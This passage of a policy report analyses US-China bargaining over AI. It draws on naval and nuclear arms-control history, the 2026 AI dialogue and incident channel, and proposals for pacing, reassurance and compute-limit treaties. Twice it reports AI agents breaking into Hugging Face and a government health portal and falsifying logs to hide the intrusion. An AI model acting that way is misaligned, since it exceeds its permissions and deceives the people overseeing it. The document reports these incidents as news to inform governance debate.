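The final treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy received 175,000 tons each. All five countries agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. The United States finished two of its 15 ships, turned two others into aircraft carriers and scrapped the rest.

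Hughes's figures show why Japan could accept a smaller fleet. Under his proposal, the United States would keep about 501,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 300,000, or 60 percent as much. If both countries had kept those ships and also finished the ones under construction, the United States would have had about 1,119,000 tons and Japan 589,000, or 53 percent. Japan planned to build more, which would have improved its position, but it could hardly afford the ships, and the Americans could have built more too. The treaty therefore gave Japan about the same relative strength as a race would have, or better, for much less money.

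Japanese naval officers had wanted 70 percent. American codebreakers were reading the delegation's telegrams and learned that the government in Tokyo would settle for 60 if it had to, so Hughes held firm. But he also accepted a ban on new fortifications and naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines. Without better bases there, the American navy would have found it very hard to fight near Japan, so Japan's smaller fleet could still defend Japanese waters.

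The American lead was also less certain than it appeared from the ships under construction, because many members of Congress wanted to cut naval spending and might have refused to pay for the whole programme. Hughes gave up ships that the United States might never have finished, while its rivals still feared them. This supports McGuire's claim that an expected gap can produce concessions. It also suggests that the leader should make its offer before the gap exists, while it still has unfinished projects to trade.

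The treaty had no inspectors, but they were hardly necessary for capital ships, which take years to build in large shipyards. Competition soon moved to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Japanese naval officers came to resent the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The treaty expired two years later. It had restrained the most expensive part of the naval race for about 15 years, but Japan did not permanently accept its weaker position.

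### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a greater lead than it had ever had in naval power. On 14 June, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. It proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy development, starting with uranium mining, and that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

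During the transition, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States kept its weapons. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order five days later. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy those they had within three months, and would settle the details of inspection afterwards. The Americans refused to give up their bombs without a reliable way to check that nobody else was making any. On 1 July, while the talks continued, they tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll.

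The commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan needed Soviet consent, which the Soviet government never gave. Five days before the vote, Soviet scientists had started their first nuclear reactor. They tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, using a design that spies had copied from the American programme. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

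Better terms probably would not have stopped the Soviet project. Stalin had ordered a full-scale effort in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, and he might have rejected any deal that left his country without a bomb. The failure is therefore better evidence that a large lead doesn't make a follower accept limits than that a more generous offer would have worked. The episode also shows that a leader can badly misjudge its lead. The United States expected its monopoly to last about four years longer than it did, while the Soviet government knew how much its spies had delivered.

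### Which case AI resembles

| | Washington treaty | Baruch Plan | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leader offered | To scrap the ships it was building, at the same time as its rivals scrapped theirs | To give up its bombs after the controls were working | No limits on its own models |
| How others could check | They could watch shipyards | They needed inspectors throughout each country | They can see data centres, but not what the chips are doing or how good unreleased models are |
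| Whether the follower could catch up | Japan couldn't afford to | The Soviet Union did so in three years, with stolen designs | Uncertain, but Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind |
| The follower's position under the deal | Weaker overall, but safe in its own waters | No bomb while the leader still had some | No terms exist |

McGuire's theory fits both historical cases. Japan didn't think it could catch up and accepted limits, while the Soviet Union thought it could and refused them. But the critics can explain the same results by the terms the United States offered, since Hughes gave up a great deal at once and Baruch would have given up nothing for some time. The rival's expectations and the American terms both differed between the two cases, so the cases can't show which mattered more.

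AI is more like atomic energy in the ways that make agreement difficult. A follower can copy much of the leader's work, and outsiders can't easily see how strong either side is. McGuire thinks any agreement with China today would be impossible to verify, yet he expects better American models to detect cheating later. They might, but he doesn't explain how, and China would have no similar way to check the United States.

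Like the naval race, the AI race is enormously expensive, and unfinished projects matter in it. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres that will mostly produce better models in the future. Washington could in principle offer to limit how it uses them, as Hughes offered to scrap unfinished ships. But Congress didn't much want to pay for the ships Hughes gave up, while the data centres have private investors who very much want them built.

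### From Beijing to Washington

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed at the May 2026 summit in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety. It cites former American officials who said such talks could help Washington learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities. The United States could benefit from this even if China never agreed to any limits.

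Two months later, AI systems gave both governments a more urgent reason to talk. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also entered a government health data portal. If similar agents entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect an American attack.

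*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, published in September 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the two governments could discuss slowing down without trusting each other. The Chinese Communist Party has spent decades suppressing threats to its rule and might regard an uncontrolled American model as another. That would give it a selfish reason to ask how American companies prevent accidents. This argument depends on fear of a disaster, as in the fourth row of the bargaining table, so it does not require a larger American lead.

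Beijing gave some signs that it might listen. Around the start of September, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post that many people read as China's conditions for talks. Under those conditions, the two sides would separate real security threats from ordinary competition, and Washington would show that any rules would also bind American companies. The post also mentioned joint testing, and possibly joint regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Chinese state media had good propaganda reasons to publish this, and a few days later they dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as a way to hold China back. Still, joint regulation of dangerous capabilities would be much closer to a real limit than anything the two governments have since agreed to.

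American officials had narrower aims. They wanted the two countries to watch together for cyberattacks carried out by AI, and suggested that companies in both countries police themselves. Less than two weeks before the talks, Bessent had said that the Chinese "won't pause", which made agreement on the pacing proposals unlikely.

On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described this as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade talks. McGuire, by contrast, wanted talks that dealt only with safety. When the same officials also negotiate tariffs and minerals, each side can more easily demand a concession in one area in return for cooperation in another.

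Trump and Xi then met in Washington for three days. The White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications but made no major breakthroughs. The White House said both countries would call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese Foreign Ministry's statement still called it AI.

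### What an incident channel would do

The announcement left open which incidents the governments would have to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would likely trigger a report. Triolo adds that both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident has to be before they tell each other. They would also need technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

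Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. The channel would be most useful if officials could quickly tell which had happened. But a government that had launched an attack could use the channel to claim it was an accident, so the other side would want evidence. Convincing evidence might reveal a company's secrets or an intelligence agency's methods, which is probably why Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

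Chinese negotiators seem to have wanted more detail too. A person close to the Chinese side said the September talks had been short of time and the two countries planned to discuss specific issues in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to CCTV. The article proposed that the two countries agree on what counts as a major risk, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a government that doesn't report them. It also called for more countries to have a say.

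These rules could make an AI accident less likely to start a conflict but would not slow AI development. Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) points out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Abiri thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Bessent moved slightly in that direction in a speech on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to use their next dialogue to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The newspaper's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Sharing test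 methods could help both countries find dangerous abilities, but neither would have to withhold a model that failed the tests.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips and on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* notes that China could still buy Nvidia's H200 with a licence. American policy was now close to McGuire's plan, which combined safety talks with more pressure on China's compute, although McGuire would also have closed that remaining legal route.

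The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed always to involve humans in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act on its own in major military operations. If this is accurate, McGuire was wrong to think that both countries would accept such a rule only for nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that the governments left the agreement out of all their written statements.

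China's account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese statement named no specific limits on military systems, and that Bessent didn't explain how much human involvement would be enough. It could mean that a commander must approve each strike, or only that a commander approves a whole operation once and lets AI choose every target, which would hardly restrict either army.

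TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring is especially difficult because the same system can advise an officer or act alone, and an outside observer might see no difference. The leaders could agree on written principles when they wanted to. In a declaration with President Putin on the same day, Trump and Xi reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

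In a speech at the summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Afterwards he said that the United States was leading "by a lot" and that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Trump said he would reject rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He could therefore accept rules on testing and accidents, but probably not a limit that would delay the most valuable American models.

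### Whether the dialogue met

The leaders' meeting was separate from the formal AI dialogue, which the governments had promised to hold by November. In late November, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave the date as the 27th and said that officials were still preparing for the meeting through the trade talks. Neither side appears to have announced by early December that it took place. The officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting, so the dialogue has not necessarily failed, but there is no public sign yet of the detailed rules on incidents that both sides expected to discuss.

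A trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks. The countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and in late November the United States announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. China's Foreign Ministry said in September that it was willing to continue the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua. Xi expects to see Trump again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If the AI dialogue survives a breakdown in the trade talks, that would be good evidence that both governments value it for its own sake.

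### What the talks show about a larger lead

None of the agreements from 2026 limits how much compute a developer can use, what abilities a model can have or how fast companies can improve their models. The measures that do restrict development or access are unilateral, such as American chip controls and the June order that briefly shut down Anthropic's best models.

McGuire predicted this for a China only months behind. After the Washington summit, VOA quoted him as saying that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could produce, because China still thought it could catch up. But the United States has not publicly offered to limit its own frontier models in exchange for Chinese limits, so nobody can tell whether China would have refused. The American government's attitude could by itself explain why no such agreement exists.

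The talks also give some support to the critics who say a leading country loses interest in limits. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States "must stay ahead", and he called American models the best defence against Chinese ones. His government took this view with a lead of less than a year, so it might be even less willing to accept limits with a two-year lead. But Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more comfortable with talks. A larger lead could therefore make an American president more willing to discuss AI but less willing to restrict it.

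The incident channel is the clearest result so far, and accidents did more than the lead to bring it about. Most measures of the gap changed little between May and September, but in July American companies revealed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The Center for American Progress also thinks the shock of these incidents made leaders in both countries more willing to talk. The incidents were a mild version of the crisis in McGuire's third way, and they led to something like the hotline of 1963. A worse accident might produce stronger rules, but relying on one would be reckless.

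The new chip restrictions will test McGuire's argument better if they widen the gap between American and Chinese AI during 2027. He would expect China to stop asking mainly for chips and start asking for limits on American models. His critics would expect China to reject any agreement that kept it behind, or the United States to refuse to limit itself. The test would be fair only if Washington offered to limit its own AI, as Hughes did when he offered to scrap unfinished American warships.

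## What the United States can do to change its rivals' choice

The United States could make sabotage and reckless racing less attractive to China by promising not to threaten its survival, by slowing its own AI development, or by signing an agreement that limits both countries. Promises would help most while Chinese leaders still doubt that an American lead would be decisive. Slowing down would probably shrink the lead less than many people in Washington assume, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. A treaty could do more, but two of the most detailed proposals would have the United States give up its lead, and the Trump administration has shown no sign of wanting to.

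### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep developing AI while convincing its rivals that it would never use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. They call this strategy restraint, and they intend it to serve American interests. A frightened rival might start a war that would badly damage the United States even if the United States won. Avoiding that war could be worth more than keeping the option to dominate.

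The hard part is making the promise believable. An aggressive government would give private assurances as readily as a peaceful one, because they cost nothing. Patell and Guest therefore consider four kinds of signal that do cost something:

| Kind of signal | When the country pays | Whether its later conduct matters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would embarrass a president who broke it |
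| Sunk costs | Now | No | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Maintaining a military base abroad |
| Reducible costs | Now | It gets something back if it keeps its promise | Leaving valuable assets with a third party |

The examples of troops and bases come from research on how states make threats believable. Reassurance is harder, because an aggressive government can copy some of these signals and then break its word. Suppose dominating China would be worth 100 to such a government, and it has already borne a sunk cost of 20 to look peaceful. It ends up with 80 if it dominates and −20 if it keeps its promise, so it still dominates. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. The aggressive government also has a stronger motive than a peaceful one to bear these costs, since an early war would end its chance to dominate. Only a penalty for breaking the promise can change its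 choice, and here the penalty would have to be at least 100.

A penalty that large may be impossible to arrange in advance. A country with overwhelming power would have little to fear from other governments' disapproval. If AI had also made it vastly richer, it could easily afford to lose a sum that seems huge today. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which leaders change or the same leader wants different things once domination becomes possible. A Chinese official who believes the current president could therefore still worry about the next one.

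The United States could avoid the need for penalties by making the promise impossible to break, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, American companies could build models that can't design decisive new weapons, or that refuse to do so even for their own government. But developers can't yet make a model refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that known models had these limits and that the United States had no secret models. Even a limited model could make scientific discoveries that people later turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the limits. Developers might try to make each model pass its limits on to the next, but this would make mistakes in the models' goals harder to correct.

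### How much reassurance is enough

A rival that already has doubts doesn't need complete reassurance. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would abuse it. The probability of the outcome it fears is the product of the three, as these invented numbers illustrate:

| Situation | Advantage is possible | United States gets it | United States abuses it | Feared outcome |
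|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reassurance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| After reassurance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| After reassurance, once the other doubts have gone | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

In Patell and Guest's model, a rival attacks if it expects to lose more by waiting than by going to war. If American domination would hurt the rival 20 times as much as a war, it attacks once the probability of domination exceeds 1/20, or 0.05. It would attack in the first row and wait in the second. In the third row, it would attack despite the same reassurance, because American progress has removed its other doubts.

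The real threshold for open war with the United States is probably much higher than 0.05, because nuclear retaliation could be almost as bad as domination. But sabotage is less risky, so a smaller fear of domination could justify it, and preventing it would take more reassurance. Forecasts of rapid American gains also weaken the doubts that make partial reassurance work, so the United States has a reason to start offering reassurance before those forecasts are widely believed in Beijing.

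### Reassuring steps within reach

Patell and Guest think several modest measures might be convincing together, even though each would be weak alone. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The government could make those rules hard to remove, limit access to any versions of the models without them, and appoint officials with long records of restraint.

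Congress could make a surprise attack politically harder to order by passing a law that requires the president to consult it first. Presidents have sometimes used limited force without asking Congress, then reported it within 48 hours and stopped within 60 days. In 2011 the government argued that its air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities", so the 60-day limit didn't apply. A consultation law would need careful wording. An earlier bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. An attack with AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition.

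Some of these steps could backfire. If the Pentagon announced special rules for secret weapons developed with AI, rivals might conclude that it would soon have such weapons.

Restraint may also offer less than Beijing wants. China's minister of state security treats foreign hacking and propaganda as threats to Communist Party rule, while Patell and Guest are mainly discussing attacks that would end a country's independence. A promise to respect China's survival would probably do little to reassure the security services unless it also covered hacking and propaganda, and the United States is very unlikely to stop spying on China.

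Patell and Guest also describe more drastic measures for a time when war looks likely:

- **Escrow:** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.
- **Active shields:** The United States could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks, or that switch off when they cross a certain border.
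- **Automatic degradation:** An American first strike would automatically disable important American assets. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar mechanism, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

The escrow idea is the most practical of these, because the United States could still use its chips and rivals could see where they were. It doesn't solve the power shift problem, since a country with far better AI might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today.

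### Slowing American development

The United States could also change what rivals expect by making its gains arrive more slowly. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on the tools this would need, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made the case in September with a plan in three steps:

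1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access like that of its own employees. The evaluators check safety practices and report incidents, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this step on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination could break the law without government support.
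3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed how a group of models could pursue a goal nobody had set. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Acting now would mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. He thinks even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

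However, Amodei warns in another passage of the essay, which Qian quotes, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. By this rule, today's lead of about seven months is too short for even a one-year delay. If the United States halved its speed and China kept its own, China would catch up in about 14 months. Amodei therefore wants stronger export controls and better defences against copying before or alongside a slowdown.

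*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Like the previous calculation, this estimate treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress.

### What a slowdown would do to the gap

ChinaTalk disputes that assumption. It argues that Chinese developers gain a great deal by following American ones, so they would probably slow down too if they had less to follow. It concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if American companies limited the compute they use for development or how far they let AI automate their research. If the companies instead developed models at full speed but waited longer to release them, ChinaTalk expects that the real lead would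 stay roughly the same and might even widen.

A rough calculation for the first kind starts from the compute ratio of 16 to 1, which should give a lead of 13 months, or six and a half after distillation. If the Americans gave up half their compute, the ratio would fall to 8 to 1 and the lead before distillation to just under ten months. A little over three months would remain if distillation still removed six and a half, or nearly five if it always removes half of the lead.

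Giving up three-quarters of their compute could erase the lead under the first assumption but would leave a lead of about three months under the second. The result therefore depends on how much less Chinese developers would gain from copying a slower leader, which nobody has measured.

Release delays work differently. Suppose China is seven months behind on public models and nine behind on unreleased ones, as ChinaTalk estimates, and American companies start to wait six months longer before each release:

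| Situation | Chinese delay after an American company finishes a model | Chinese delay after its release |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 9 months | 7 months |
| Six-month wait, and China depends entirely on released models | 15 months | 7 months |
| Six-month wait, and China depends on them for half its progress | 12 months | 4 months |
| Six-month wait, and China doesn't depend on them at all | 9 months | 1 month |

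The real lead doesn't shrink in any of these cases, although American companies may lose customers because their public models are less far ahead. But hiding models isn't pacing in Amodei's sense, since the companies could still use them to speed up their research. Although this kind of slowdown best preserves the American lead, it may reassure China the least, because American progress would be harder to see. That could make an attack more likely.

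Policies to widen the lead could also make a slowdown riskier. If American companies stopped nearly all distillation of their models, China would fall further behind, but its remaining progress would depend less on American progress. China would then be more likely to keep its pace when American companies slowed down. This weakens an argument Qian heard repeatedly in Washington, that the United States should first stop the copying and could then feel safe slowing down.

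### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Qian doubts that Americans would ever feel far enough ahead to slow down, because their fear of China rests more on supposed strengths such as its engineers and data than on tests of AI models.

Qian finds the evidence for these strengths weak. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. China's surveillance system collects a lot of data, but developers increasingly need specialised tasks for the later stages of training. One estimate puts those stages at 55 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute by late 2026, up from 5 percent in early 2024.

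If Qian is right, extending the lead from seven months to 14 might not make Americans more willing to slow down. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead" without saying how large a lead would be enough. The government could test its own sincerity by naming a sufficient lead in advance, for example by promising to slow development once Chinese models were 12 months behind on a particular set of tests. But officials could later change the threshold or the tests, so China would have little reason to rely on the promise.

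### A limit on ability

Limits on what models can do would target the danger more directly than limits on speed, and they resemble safety policies that AI companies already have. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives the examples of restricting AI that can copy itself without human help, do a large share of today's mental work, or carry out cyberattacks above a certain level. But nobody has yet defined levels of ability in a way that developers couldn't manipulate, and governments might disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict.

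Even with a reliable measure, American companies would reach any limit first and have to wait, while Chinese companies could catch up. Such a limit would reassure China more than a slower American pace would, but the United States would have less reason to accept it unless China agreed to stop at the same level.

### Agreements that bind both countries

An agreement could address the fear that China would use an American slowdown to overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the two countries reach such an agreement and superintelligence arrives in 2040, instead of in 2030 as it would have without the agreement. The group calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a forecast.

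Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a stricter agreement that would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as it remains dangerous, perhaps for decades. Finke mainly considers a temporary limit on training compute and focuses on how it should end.

| | Plan A | Indefinite halt | Temporary compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leader gives up | Its lead, and secrecy about how it trains models | Its lead, and the right to train larger models | Its freedom to train with more compute |
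| What the follower gains | A tie, and access to the leader's methods | A rival that has stopped | A limit on the leader's largest advantage |
| How others check | Joint control of chips and audits of data centres | Inspections of chips and checks on researchers | Similar methods, but nobody can switch off another country's chips |
| What happens if a country leaves | New data centres are lost | It loses access to AI chips and may face sanctions or sabotage | It gives four months' notice |

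#### What each side gives up

Plan A would, in some ways, require the most from the United States. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its main aims as slower research, more transparency, and power spread among more companies and countries. Kokotajlo explains in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, that AI companies would publish how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. Other countries would then catch up, and Kokotajlo thinks this would be good because he believes no company or president should control the only powerful AI.

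Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the Plan A scenario's text, argues that China would accept the plan because it is losing the race, would get an enforced tie, and shares the fear of losing control of AI. Both countries would raise a common limit on AI capability until the mid-2030s, then pause while expert-level AI helped researchers work out how to make more capable systems safe.

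The enforced tie is also the main reason to doubt that the United States would agree. A government that expects a large lead has more to lose from a tie than one that is only slightly ahead. Kokotajlo answers that a lead also endangers the country that has it, since its own AI could turn on its people or help a leader seize power. Plan A estimates only a 5–20 percent chance that its proposal, or something like it, will happen. Even if it did, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

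The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 calculations. The Chinese model R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, used about four times that many, so the ban would prevent anyone from training a model like it. Companies could continue to use existing models and build specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, but they think the risk of human extinction matters more.

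The leader gives up less under Finke's version, because companies could still improve their data and methods. That version would reduce America's advantage in compute without removing its advantage in research. Finke suggests that the size of the gap would affect the terms for raising the limit. With a wider gap, negotiators could choose conditions that match the danger more closely, even if they were harder to verify, as long as the leading country cared most about safety.

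#### How they would check compliance

In the first step of Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would jointly supervise the few companies that make advanced chips, find existing chips through sales records, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both countries can audit. The AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5 percent of its current stock, the hidden chips would amount to about 69,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Huawei has at its Horinger site. The group calculates that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to cause an intelligence explosion.

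In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that such a system would still require each country to trust the initial chip count, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a government a reason to stay in the agreement once its relative power has changed. This is a better objection than the general claim that China would cheat. Many of the systems Plan A needs also don't exist yet, though the equipment for data centres should take only one or two years to develop, according to Astral Codex Ten.

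Scher and colleagues would put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. They would also restrict research, because better methods reduce the compute needed to train a model. If that compute keeps falling about threefold a year, as it has historically, training that needs 10^24 calculations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years. Their draft exempts training below 10^22 from monitoring, so without limits on research, inspectors would soon miss dangerous projects. To enforce those limits, inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Checking what people think and discuss is much harder than counting chips, and it would be especially hard for foreigners in China.

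Limits on data centres are still easier to verify than many limits on weapons. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in areas such as weapons. Trump and Xi's reported agreement on human involvement in military decisions could therefore be harder to verify than a limit on AI training, even though it sounds more modest.

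#### What happens when a country leaves

An agreement that collapses could be more dangerous than no agreement. Kokotajlo points out that companies would have accumulated 10 or even 100 times as much compute while the deal lasted, so a new race would be much faster. Plan A proposes that if the deal collapses, the data centres built since it began should be destroyed. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres, or both could build them where the rival can destroy them without killing anyone. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

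This is similar to Patell and Guest's escrow, but it applies to both countries and grows with their compute, so the penalty keeps up better with the power at stake. It would also give each government a way to cripple the other's economy in a crisis. Destroying chips would give the United States back its advantage in older chips, but it would not fully restore the old balance, because China would keep everything it had learned from published American research.

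The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would bar countries outside it from having unsupervised AI chips that could lead to superintelligence. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take stronger action to disrupt the project. These threats might work against a small country. But if the United States or China left the agreement, the other would have to enforce the rules against a nuclear power, and the two would return to deterring each other with sabotage.

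Finke assumes the agreement would have few means of enforcement beyond damage to a violator's reputation. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also leave with four months' notice because of extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. Finke chose four months because that is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

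That might be long enough to respond to a newcomer, but it gives China little protection if the United States leaves. If American AI advanced at twice its old speed, it would make eight months' worth of progress, more than the present lead, in four months. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause much like Finke's, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states, so Chinese negotiators have an obvious reason to ask for a longer notice period. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years. But a longer period would make the agreement less attractive to a leader worried about secret projects elsewhere.

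#### How a deal might begin

Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough to sign their agreement now, so they propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. One option is to require companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research. If ChinaTalk's estimates are right, the United States could try a moderate limit without losing its lead. Before promising anything themselves, Chinese leaders could then see whether American companies had slowed down, provided they trusted the evaluators' reports.

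## Russia, American allies and other states

No country besides the United States and China can expect to build the world's best AI models in the next few years. Other governments have to decide whose models to use, how much to build themselves, and what they can offer or threaten to get access. A growing American lead makes access more valuable but also gives Washington more reason to restrict it. In June 2026 an American order cut foreign users off from Anthropic's two strongest models for up to 18 days. European politicians called for more independence, but it is hard to show that any government changed its policy as a result. Russia is unusual because it has a very large nuclear arsenal and almost no frontier AI.

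### What a larger lead does to each option

Analysts often call countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada middle powers because they are wealthy and influential but can't match the two leaders. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues (2026) argue that a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast frontier AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open-weight alternatives. If the premium is small, a country loses little by using a cheaper model. If it is large and progress is fast, they expect the United States to restrict its best models much more aggressively.

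| Option | What it offers | Effect of a growing American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Depend on American models | The best abilities, without the expense of developing them | Access is worth more, but losing it does more harm |
| Use Chinese open-weight models | Low prices, and nobody can withdraw a downloaded model | They become a poorer substitute but remain a useful backup |
| Build limited capacity at home | Control over essential services and sensitive data | It can't replace frontier models but insures against losing them |
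| Press for common rules | Warning of accidents and some influence over safety | Rules matter more, but the leader may be less willing to accept them |
| Bargain with chips, energy or minerals | Something the leaders need | Worth more as long as American companies can't replace the supply |
| Rely on nuclear weapons | Protection against invasion | Little changes unless AI can defeat nuclear deterrence, which many specialists doubt |

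A simple calculation shows why dependence can become less attractive as American models improve. Suppose an open-weight model is worth 1 to a country and an American model is worth 1 + g. The country has a probability q of losing access, and a sudden switch to the open-weight model would do harm h. Depending on the American model is better on average if

(1 − q)g > qh

With invented values of g = 0.2, q = 0.1 and h = 0.5, the expected benefit is 0.18 and the expected harm is 0.05, so the country should buy the American model. In a second case, the American lead has grown and the premium g has tripled to 0.6, but Washington has become more protective, so q is 0.4, and the country's economy relies more on AI, so h is 1. The expected benefit is now 0.36 and the expected harm is 0.40, so the country should not buy. If it keeps a backup ready that holds h at 0.5, the expected harm falls to 0.20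 and the American model is worth buying again. Open-weight models and modest domestic capacity can therefore be good investments even if they never come close to the frontier.

### The June 2026 suspension

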